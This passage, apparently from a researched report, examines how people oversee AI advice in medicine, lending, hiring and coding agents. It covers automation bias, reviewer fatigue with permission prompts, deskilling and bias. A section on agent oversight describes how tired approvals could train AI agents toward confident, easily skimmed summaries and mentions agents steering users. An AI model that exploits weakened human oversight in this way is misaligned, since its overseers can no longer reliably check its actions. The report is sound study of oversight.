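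This result depends on radiologists making the two mistakes. If they were Bayesians and missed diagnoses were expensive, most cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's output. Even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because a Bayesian radiologist would reach the same decision and paying for her time would not change it.

A hospital could turn the calculation into a deferral rule, but it would need care because the calculation treats each abnormality separately, whereas a radiologist normally reports on the whole X-ray. It also assumes that radiologists would work as they did in the experiment, even after learning that they were now sent only the cases the AI found hard. CheXpert dates from 2019 and gives only numbers, and Agarwal and colleagues say the finding may not carry over to generative AI, which a doctor can question.

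Doctors can neglect a language model's advice too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians written cases to diagnose and let a random half use a language model as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have gained little because they asked the model poor questions, not because they dismissed good answers. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found distrust of algorithms, and that this distrust is strongest among highly trained experts.

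Reviewers seem to distrust machine advice less as they gain experience with it at work, though it isn't clear that this is an improvement. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists whose hospital system had introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs (pulmonary embolism). The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was better than they had thought, or they may have stopped questioning it. The patients' death rate did not change, but it is too crude a measure to show which explanation is right.

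### Giving way to bad advice

Other experiments have caught doctors making the opposite mistake, usually by planting errors in the advice.

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's real recommendations, which were free of errors. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the partly faulty advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases in which they appeared, they lowered scores on those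 cases by about 28 points. The effect was this large even though only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much of the difference in scores came from bad advice misleading physicians. Part of the difference may have come from good advice, which presumably raised the scores of the physicians who received it. The trial also had no group without the training, so although it shows that the course did not make physicians immune to bad advice, it cannot show whether the course helped.

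*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much bigger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on the standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

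Doctors can also hold on to a machine's mistake while evidence against it builds up. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI classified patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment, and doctors then chose whom to treat and saw who recovered. The classification was wrong, because the treatment worked equally well for everyone in one experiment and did nothing in another. In both, the doctors gave it more often to the supposedly sensitive patients and judged it more effective for them. Aranzazu Viñas, who led the research, said in Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) that this was partly a causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when it doesn't. The doctors' choices may have strengthened the illusion, because treating the "sensitive" patients more often meant that they saw more of them recover after treatment and had fewer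 untreated ones for comparison.

The disease in that study was fictitious, so the doctors had no medical knowledge against which to check the classification. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, the physicians did have relevant skill, and the AI became less accurate as they worked. The researchers told them that the AI had been right 96% of the time in testing. It was then right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed the sound wave of a different recording from the one being played, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

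Even when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 18 of the 48 physicians said it had become less reliable. Their average trust in it fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Half of the physicians gave their own answer to each recording before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these answers stayed about the same throughout, but the physicians became less confident in them, and this confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians blamed themselves when they and the AI disagreed.

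That was reasonable at first, given the 96% figure, but not by the end. Suppose a physician is right about 75% of the time by ear and the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, she should expect to disagree with it on roughly 27% of recordings. When every recommendation is wrong, she will disagree with about 75% of them. If the AI were still working properly, the chance of seven or more disagreements in ten recordings would be under 1%. She could therefore have detected the failure by counting disagreements, without knowing any of the right answers. People may not naturally keep such a count, but software could easily do it for them.

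### How the same person can trust too little and too much

Experts in these studies give too little weight to advice from an AI that performs better than they do, yet they follow advice from a faulty one. These findings conflict less than they seem to.

A reviewer who can't tell right advice from wrong will give both about the same weight, which is too little for the right advice and too much for the wrong. The heart-sound results fit this. If physicians had overturned 58% of wrong recommendations and 16% of right ones throughout, they would have been about as accurate as the real physicians on both the first ten recordings and the last ten. They would have looked too sceptical at the start and too trusting at the end, even though they treated the advice the same way throughout.

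The design of an experiment also affects whether people appear to trust an AI too little or too much. If the AI is better than most of the participants, anyone who doesn't follow it nearly all the time will appear to neglect it. If the researchers plant an error, the ideal weight on that piece of advice is zero, and anyone who gives it any weight will appear to trust the AI too much. Half of the cases in the Pakistani trial had planted errors, as did 30% of the later mammograms. Doctors who followed the AI in these trials may have been using a policy that is sensible when an AI is wrong 5% of the time. The trials are good evidence of what happens when an AI suddenly becomes much worse than its reputation, as it could after a malfunction or an attack, but much weaker evidence of whether doctors rely too heavily on an AI that is working normally.

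Double counting can also make people seem to trust the AI too much when they actually give it little weight. The radiologist who went from 50% to 59% gave the AI about a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule requires, but someone who saw only her final answer might conclude that the AI had influenced her too much.

Reviewers also differ from each other. In the radiology experiment, 48% of radiologists did better with the AI. In the pulmonary embolism study, some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. A department's average can therefore show mild neglect of the machine's advice when some reviewers ignore it and others defer to it.

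Trust also depends on what people have seen the machine do. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build that trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was still performing within the expected range. A reviewer who rarely learns the right answers will notice only the errors that are obvious to him, which may be a poor guide to how often the machine is wrong.

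### Explanations

Designers often hope that if a machine gives its reasons, people will notice when the reasons are bad. The evidence for this is mixed.

In a study in the medical journal JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues tested how clinicians diagnosed patients with a normal AI and with one the researchers had deliberately biased. According to McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians were right on 73.0% of diagnoses without AI. The normal AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, but the difference explanations made to the biased AI's effect was not statistically significant. Unlike the Pakistani trial, this study measured how clinicians did without AI, so it shows that bad advice was worse than none. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an accompanying editorial warning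 that time pressure would probably make such errors worse in practice.

*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a more recent experiment with language models, which had better results. In it, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, with the model's output in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most. A differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the findings, made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

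One plausible reason is that a radiologist can compare each step of an argument with the scan. If the model's reasoning relies on a fracture and she can see that there isn't one, she knows where it went wrong. A list of possible conditions gives her little to check, and it can make a wrong diagnosis look like the result of careful thought. If this is right, an explanation helps to the extent that the reviewer can test its claims against her own evidence. For example, a loan officer could check the claim that an applicant earns €1,400 a month against her payslip, but he could do much less with the claim that income was an important factor in her score.

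### Confidence scores and warnings

A machine's advice can also include a confidence level, so that people know when to rely on it. CheXpert gave the radiologists probabilities, but these made their readings worse when the AI was unsure. The radiologists should have relied mostly on their own reading when the probability was 40%, but many seem to have taken that figure as a moderately strong reason to suspect an abnormality.

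General warnings have not worked well either, and they don't identify which advice to reject. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average verdict of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to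 13.9).

This is one of the more encouraging results for any remedy, but the physicians received both cues together, so the benefit could have come from either. The overall score also combines cases with good and bad advice, so the cues may have improved it both by encouraging physicians to accept good advice and by helping them spot bad advice.

The traffic light nudges people and also gives them three more opinions on the case. Those opinions were probably most useful here because the researchers had inserted the errors on purpose, and other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When a model makes an error naturally, other models often make it too, and the light may well be green. A hospital that wants to use such a light should first test it on errors the model made by itself.

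### Judging first

Another common proposal is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. This is meant to make them examine the evidence properly and treat the machine's answer as a reason to think again, instead of starting from that answer and looking for support for it. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique.

In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who judged each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation were no more accurate overall than those who saw it before answering. On the last ten recordings, where every recommendation was wrong, they were less accurate, at 52% against 65%. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and the sounds and pictures in that block were mismatched. But the result does not support the expectation that judging first protects people from a failing AI.

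The physicians who judged first were more accurate in their initial answers than in their final ones. Since the AI was always wrong at the end, every time they switched to its answer they gave up a correct one. They had done the independent thinking that the technique is meant to produce, but they didn't trust it. Judging first may work better for people who have good reason to be confident, or who know how often they are right. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who better estimated their own accuracy gained more from AI. Experience and unaided skill did not reliably predict who would gain.

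Judging first also does not prevent double counting. A radiologist who has written down 50% because of a shadow can still take the AI's 30% as further evidence of disease. In one version of the radiology experiment, participants assessed all fifty of their patients without the AI before seeing its output. The estimates that revealed both mistakes include their answers, but Agarwal and colleagues pooled these with answers from another version.

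Recording the first answer also spares the reviewer from having to combine it with the machine's. A hospital can combine the radiologist's probability with the AI's using a formula fitted to past cases, which allows for how much the two overlap. Agarwal and colleagues obtained the AUC of 0.88 this way. The gain over the AI's 0.85 is modest, and the radiologists did not know that anyone would use their answers like this. A radiologist who knew that a formula would dilute her opinion might exaggerate it to get the result she wanted, and her answers would then differ from those used to fit the formula.

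## Why reviewers stop checking: attention, effort and skill

Some reviewers weigh the machine's advice badly, but many stop looking at the case at all. A loan officer who signs 200 refusals in an afternoon may have lost concentration, decided that reading the files isn't worth the trouble, or forgotten how to assess a loan without the score. These problems look the same in the bank's records but need different remedies.

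### When approval becomes a habit

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, provide some of the best data on lapses of attention. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user's permission before each command. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes for a whole task.

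By itself, the 97% approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers have stopped checking, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, though developers may reject a plan because they want something else built. Many people turn the prompts off, which is a clearer sign that they are tired of them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

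To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

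The testers added almost nothing to the automated check. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product, and it published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check stopped safe commands in the experiment. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the testers became worse at recognising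 danger or just more reluctant to interrupt.

These are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the catch rate of a developer protecting a real company's database. But that developer would have to catch more than six times that share of dangerous commands to match the automated check. The automated check also had the better record among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review: 2.4% of the sessions using it contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of the manually approved ones. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

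People had trouble staying attentive to automated systems long before coding agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Some plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

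A developer facing a stream of prompts is busier than someone watching a dial that rarely moves, but for both, looking carefully almost never changes what they do next.

### Why a better machine gets less checking

A bank officer who is rested and able to concentrate may still choose not to read the files. The better the machine, the more sensible skipping them seems to him, even if the bank would prefer that he read them.

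Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse this choice with a model adapted from a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole on when a boss should let a subordinate decide. Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority from real authority, which tends to go to whoever knows most about the options. In their model the boss could investigate the options herself, whereas in Athey and colleagues' version an AI does this.

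Suppose the bank must choose a loan for each business customer. One possible loan would earn the bank €1,000. Another, the officer's favourite, would earn it €900. Some of the others would lose so much money that offering nothing is better than choosing blindly, and at the start nobody knows which loan is which. Events then unfold in four steps:

1. The bank gives the final say either to the machine or to the officer.
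2. The officer decides how hard to study the file. More study gives him a better chance of learning which loan is which, but each extra bit of certainty costs him more effort than the last.
3. The machine identifies the bank's best loan with probability *E*, which the officer knows in advance. Otherwise it gives no answer.
4. Whoever lacks the final say reports what they have found, and the other one chooses.

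If the machine has the final say, the officer's work matters only when the machine finds nothing, so his reward for studying is proportional to 1 − *E*. If the officer has the final say, his work can matter in every case, but he loses less by not studying because he can accept the machine's suggestion. Let *β* be the value he places on the bank's best loan, as a fraction of the value he places on his favourite. His reward for studying is then proportional to 1 − *βE*, which is at least as large as 1 − *E*, so he studies at least as hard when he is in charge. Both rewards shrink as the machine improves.

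The table shows this for an officer who values the bank's best loan half as much as his own favourite and who, without a machine, would learn what he needs to know in 80% of cases. The effort of studying is assumed to rise with the square of his chance of learning it.

| How often the machine finds the best loan | Officer's success rate, machine in charge | Bank earns per customer | Officer's success rate, officer in charge | Bank earns per customer |
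|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | – | – | 80% | €720 |
| 20% | 64% | €661 | 72% | €704 |
| 50% | 40% | €680 | 60% | €740 |
| 90% | 8% | €907 | 44% | €900 |

If a machine succeeds half the time and makes the final decision, the bank is worse off than with no machine, because the officer stops trying. If the officer makes the final decision instead, the bank earns more than it would without the machine. With the weakest machine, the bank loses money whoever decides. A bank may therefore rationally refuse a machine that would find some good loans, or hold back improvements to one it already has. This no longer holds once the machine is good enough. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the bank should let it decide, even though the officer will then do almost nothing.

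An officer can keep formal authority while real authority moves to the machine. When the officer is in charge and the machine succeeds 50% of the time, 20% of cases are ones where he has learned nothing and takes its suggestion. When the machine succeeds 90% of the time, about half are.

Athey and colleagues describe four designs that can be best in different circumstances. A *replacement* AI is good enough to decide, and the firm keeps improving it. An *augmentation* AI advises a person who has the final say and whose effort doesn't drop much as the AI improves. An *unreliable* AI has the final say, but the firm leaves it less capable than it could be so that people keep working. An *antagonistic* AI advises a person in charge and tends to suggest things that person dislikes. Athey explained to Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, that people try harder when they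 are "not that happy with the outcome when they don't pay attention".

The weakness of this last design is that people work harder to get what they themselves want. That suits the bank in the example, because the officer's favourite loan is nearly as good as the best one, but it would not suit an employer with a prejudiced hiring manager. In Miller's article, an unbiased AI might motivate such a manager to read every application, but only to make a case for hiring someone who looks like him.

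The basic model also describes a search for good options more than a check for bad ones, since its machine either finds the best loan or gives no answer. A reviewer's main problem is a machine that gives wrong answers as readily as right ones. The model also leaves out a risk to firms that make their machines worse on purpose. Bainbridge had already warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if designers artificially raise its failure rate to keep them alert.

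### Recruiters with a good AI and a worse one

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick candidates for interview on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told recruiters how accurate their AI was and let them practise with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

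Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, opened more of the applicant's details and followed the AI's recommendations less often. They were also slightly more accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that also took into account how confident the recruiters were, not on the simple measure of right and wrong decisions.

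Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates each group's accuracy from the published results. Recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the worse AI and 74% with the better one. If those with the better AI had accepted everything it recommended, they would have been right 85% of the time. They did worse than that because they overruled it too often. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people put less effort into checking a better machine, but it doesn't show that the reduced effort made their decisions less accurate.

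Collins also doubts that the small difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The two descriptions of the AI differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One said that the AI had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", and the other said that it had been performing "well" and had made "some mistakes". The recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the numbers.

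### A sudden switch

A better machine can lower the quality of decisions even if the people using it are not lazy in any ordinary sense. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task himself, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. He makes no mistakes in reasoning and knows exactly how good the AI is, but he cares less about errors than his employer does.

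Suppose a loan officer is right on 75% of difficult files and the machine on 65%. An error costs him €140, perhaps through his bonus, and working through a file himself takes effort that he values at €10. He is poor at spotting the machine's errors, so checking its answers isn't worth his time. Accepting them unchecked would cost him an average of €14 per file in extra errors and save him €10 of effort, so he works through the files himself. Then the bank improves the machine to 70%. Accepting its answers now costs him only €7 per file in extra errors, so he stops working through the files, and the bank's accuracy on them falls from 75% to 70%.

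The change comes all at once, when the machine reaches about 68%. The officer reads every file with the machine at 67% and none at 69%, so a manager who checked on him at 67% would have no warning. Huang and colleagues show that the change is gradual if handing over more of the work becomes steadily less attractive to the worker, but quality can still fall. Workers who are good at spotting errors have less of this problem because checking is worth the effort for them, so the same AI can improve one employee's work and damage another's.

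Huang and colleagues show how a firm could estimate the model's quantities, using data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without an AI. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time and got every finding right on 15 X-rays instead of 17. The two-X-ray difference could easily be chance, but the model describes this kind of trade between accuracy and speed.

Developers describe making similar trade-offs. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company as the interviewers. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Reading the agent's code was hard, so some took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This shortcut is reasonable for most code, but it will miss any error that the tests don't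 cover.

### When the reviewer can no longer do the work

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that automation erodes the skills people need to supervise it. An operator who runs a chemical plant by hand knows how far to turn a valve and how long to wait for the effect. After years of watching a computer do this, he may be no more skilled than an inexperienced operator. Yet he will normally have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

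The operator's understanding of the plant fades as well, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. He also lacks a sense of what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but in an emergency he has to act at once.

The next generation of reviewers may be less skilled. Bainbridge observed that the operators of her day had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had also learned their job before the risk score existed.

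The study people now cite most often for this argument is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and afterwards used it on some days and not on others. The study compared procedures done without the AI in the three months or so before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

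The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things had changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Procedures in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, so some of the decline may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period.

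Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. That difference could be chance. But if lost skill were the whole explanation, we would expect the AI to make up for more of it, so the patients or the workload had probably changed too.

It is also doubtful that the doctors lost skill. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such systems may become less motivated and less focused when they work without them. That would be a problem of effort or attention, which might go away much faster than a loss of skill.

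van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's own title, offer a kinder interpretation that they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as making sure that they have seen the whole bowel. This is harmful, they argue, only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses and not to settle the question.

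The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a longer Japanese study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies and found no decline in procedures done without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, even when the AI was off, while those who were less good neither improved nor declined. The study covered only one centre, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI, so it doesn't refute the Polish result. Together, the two studies leave open whether AI makes these doctors worse, and they may instead learn from it.

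The evidence from aviation is somewhat firmer. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total experience did. They also cite simulator evidence that pilots who rely on automation keep their hand skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is a concern for reviewers because their work is nearly all thinking.

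### Organisations that let skill go

An organisation may let its reviewers' skill decline even if it foresees this. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation uses an automated checker and human experts to find errors, and must pay to keep the experts in practice. The better the checker is, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less of it.

In their numerical example, an organisation with a weak checker finds 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first breaks down. With a very good checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. The second organisation still has lower expected costs overall, because breakdowns are rare and it starts rebuilding skill as soon as one happens. But a hospital or nuclear plant that must never miss most of its errors, even briefly, would have to set a minimum level of skill and pay for it separately.

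These numbers illustrate a model and are not measurements. But they show why the usual plan, to have experienced staff take over if the system fails, needs evidence that the staff still can.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to follow a long stream of plans, commands and results that appear faster than anyone can read them, while also trying to get a job done. Users tire and approve without looking. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at the thinking they would need to judge it.

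Mitchell and colleagues add that this could feed back into the agents. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and they often judge agents partly by how users respond. A tired user approves a vague but smoothly written plan that an alert user might reject. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will check even less. This can happen even without the agent steering users towards a particular option, which would be a further problem.

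The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't measure it. Much of their evidence for lasting harm comes from users' own reports and from studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This difference is a good reason to think that supervising agents is hard, but a weaker reason to think that people get worse at it over time.

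In their slogan, they also blame oversight for a loss of skill that mostly happens when oversight stops. Developers practise reading code when they review an agent's code carefully, but not when they click "approve" out of fatigue or because the tests passed. If these lapses of attention and effort go on long enough, they can lead to a loss of skill.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A bank can plant errors in its loan officer's files and change the conditions to find out why he misses them. If he catches them in the morning but not after two hours of files, the cause is attention. If he starts catching them when they affect his pay, the cause is effort. If he still can't find an error when he is fresh, well paid for catching it and aware that the file contains one, he lacks the skill.

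Fewer prompts help with attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agents ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and that they present a completed logical unit of work instead of interrupting at every step. But Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so removing the later prompts would not have made them good reviewers of the earlier ones. Asking people to approve plans may engage them more, as the 39% rejection rate suggests, but a person who approves a sensible plan hasn't checked whether the agent follows it.

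**Planted test cases** also help keep the reviewer attentive, by providing something to find. They raised detection in the letter-search experiment by Becker and colleagues, and they let a manager see when someone has stopped looking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, but warn that the tests are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to rate employees. To avoid the loss of trust that Bainbridge feared, the bank should reveal each planted error straight away, as airports do, so that the officer doesn't blame the machine for it.

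**Paying for errors caught** gives the officer a reason to make the effort, but the bonus must be large when errors are rare. Suppose that reading a file properly still takes effort he values at €10, and that he finds half of the errors in the files he reads. If the machine is wrong in 10% of files, he catches one error in every 20 files, so the bank must pay him €200 per error to make reading worthwhile. If the machine is wrong in only 2% of files, he catches one in every 100, and the bonus must be €1,000. Planting errors in another 8% of files would bring the bonus back to about €200. The bank would still pay around €10 a file on average, but the officer would receive smaller bonuses more often.

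If the bank pays only for catching errors, the officer will also overturn too many correct answers. It should deduct something for each wrong override, so that he overrides an answer only when his evidence meets the threshold that suits the bank. Even then, the results may disappoint. Dell'Acqua offered recruiters up to $20 for accuracy, on top of wages that averaged about $40 for the hour, and they still put less work into checking the better AI. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did no better with a bonus. In the model by Huang and colleagues, rewarding the checking itself makes more workers check, provided that the employer can observe it. But if a bank measured checking by how long a file stayed open, officers would soon leave files open without checking them.

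**Practice without the machine** addresses skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, giving them a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off, in real work or in simulation, and to record doctors' performance separately with and without it. The loan officer could practise on old files for which the bank knows whether the borrower repaid.

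Some industries already require such practice. Gan and Gan note that in the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay on active status, and an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules only set minimum hours and landings, so regulators still need tests, such as the one reactor operators take every year, to find out whether the practice is enough.

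Reviewers need to practise before a failure, because training takes time to work. If they lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to have any effect, Gan and Gan's formula implies an organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs. While it waits for training to take effect, it can ask reviewers to raise the alarm more readily. In the example with the very good checker, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% raises the share of errors found at the start of a breakdown from 21.5% to 50.6%.

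## Whether human review removes bias

A loan officer can review every automated decision with care and skill and still leave the bank's lending unfair to one group. He may not notice that the machine is biased, or he may notice but correct it too little or in the wrong direction. He may also add a bias of his own and make the lending less fair than it would have been without him.

### A fair machine and an unfair result

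Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants are equally likely to repay, and the bank's system approves 60% of each. The officer can reject applicants the system approved or approve applicants it rejected.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the system | 600 (60%) | 600 (60%) |
| Refusals the officer turns into approvals | 80 of 400 | 20 of 400 |
| Approvals the officer turns into refusals | 30 of 600 | 60 of 600 |
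| Approved in the end | 650 (65%) | 560 (56%) |

The officer has created a gap of nine percentage points, although he might be able to give a sensible reason for each of his 190 overrides.

A manager who looked only at how often he overruled the system would miss this. He overruled it for 11% of group A and 8% of group B, so he seems to have interfered less with group B. To see it, he would have to count approvals and refusals separately.

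At a real bank, the two groups might differ in how likely they are to repay, so a gap in approval rates wouldn't prove that anyone had acted unfairly. Researchers call a gap *unwarranted* if it remains between people who would have had the same outcome, such as borrowers who would all have repaid.

### Noticing is not enough

People who get help from a machine can make errors that they would rarely make alone. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, some with help from an AI. The AI was "biased" only in the sense that it consistently misclassified one kind of pattern. Participants who had its help made more errors on those patterns than participants who didn't, and both groups made almost no errors on the rest.

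Most people do notice errors of this sort. In a similar experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 82% of participants reported noticing that the AI made errors, and 93% did if the researchers had warned them that it might. But those participants could check each answer by looking at the cells, whereas a loan officer who reads a refused woman's file can't see what score a man with the same finances would have received.

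Reviewers may correct some errors less than others, even when the right answer is easy to work out. In an experiment by Goulas and colleagues, Greek teachers reviewed a pupil's mark and could see which of the pupil's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw a mark that was three points too harsh, and others saw one that was three points too generous. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI.

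When teachers reviewed a mark that was too harsh, their own marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error for marks attributed to a colleague. The attribution made no clear difference to how they corrected generous marks.

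The teachers deferred to the AI even though they rated it as less able than a colleague in both cases. The difference in ratings was smaller when the mark was harsh, and Goulas and colleagues suggest that people take harshness as a sign of competence. This is tentative, because the teachers gave their ratings after they had chosen their own marks. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and a school might well pick such teachers to supervise an AI. The experiment can't firmly establish that other teachers responded differently to the label.

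The experiment didn't vary who the pupil was, so it didn't test discrimination. But its result is still relevant, because a biased machine often harms one group by being too harsh on it. Suppose an AI marks one group of pupils three points too low and everyone else correctly. If teachers corrected the harsh marks as they did here and left the others alone, the first group would still be about 1.6 points behind.

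### Recruiters and bankers who knew about the bias

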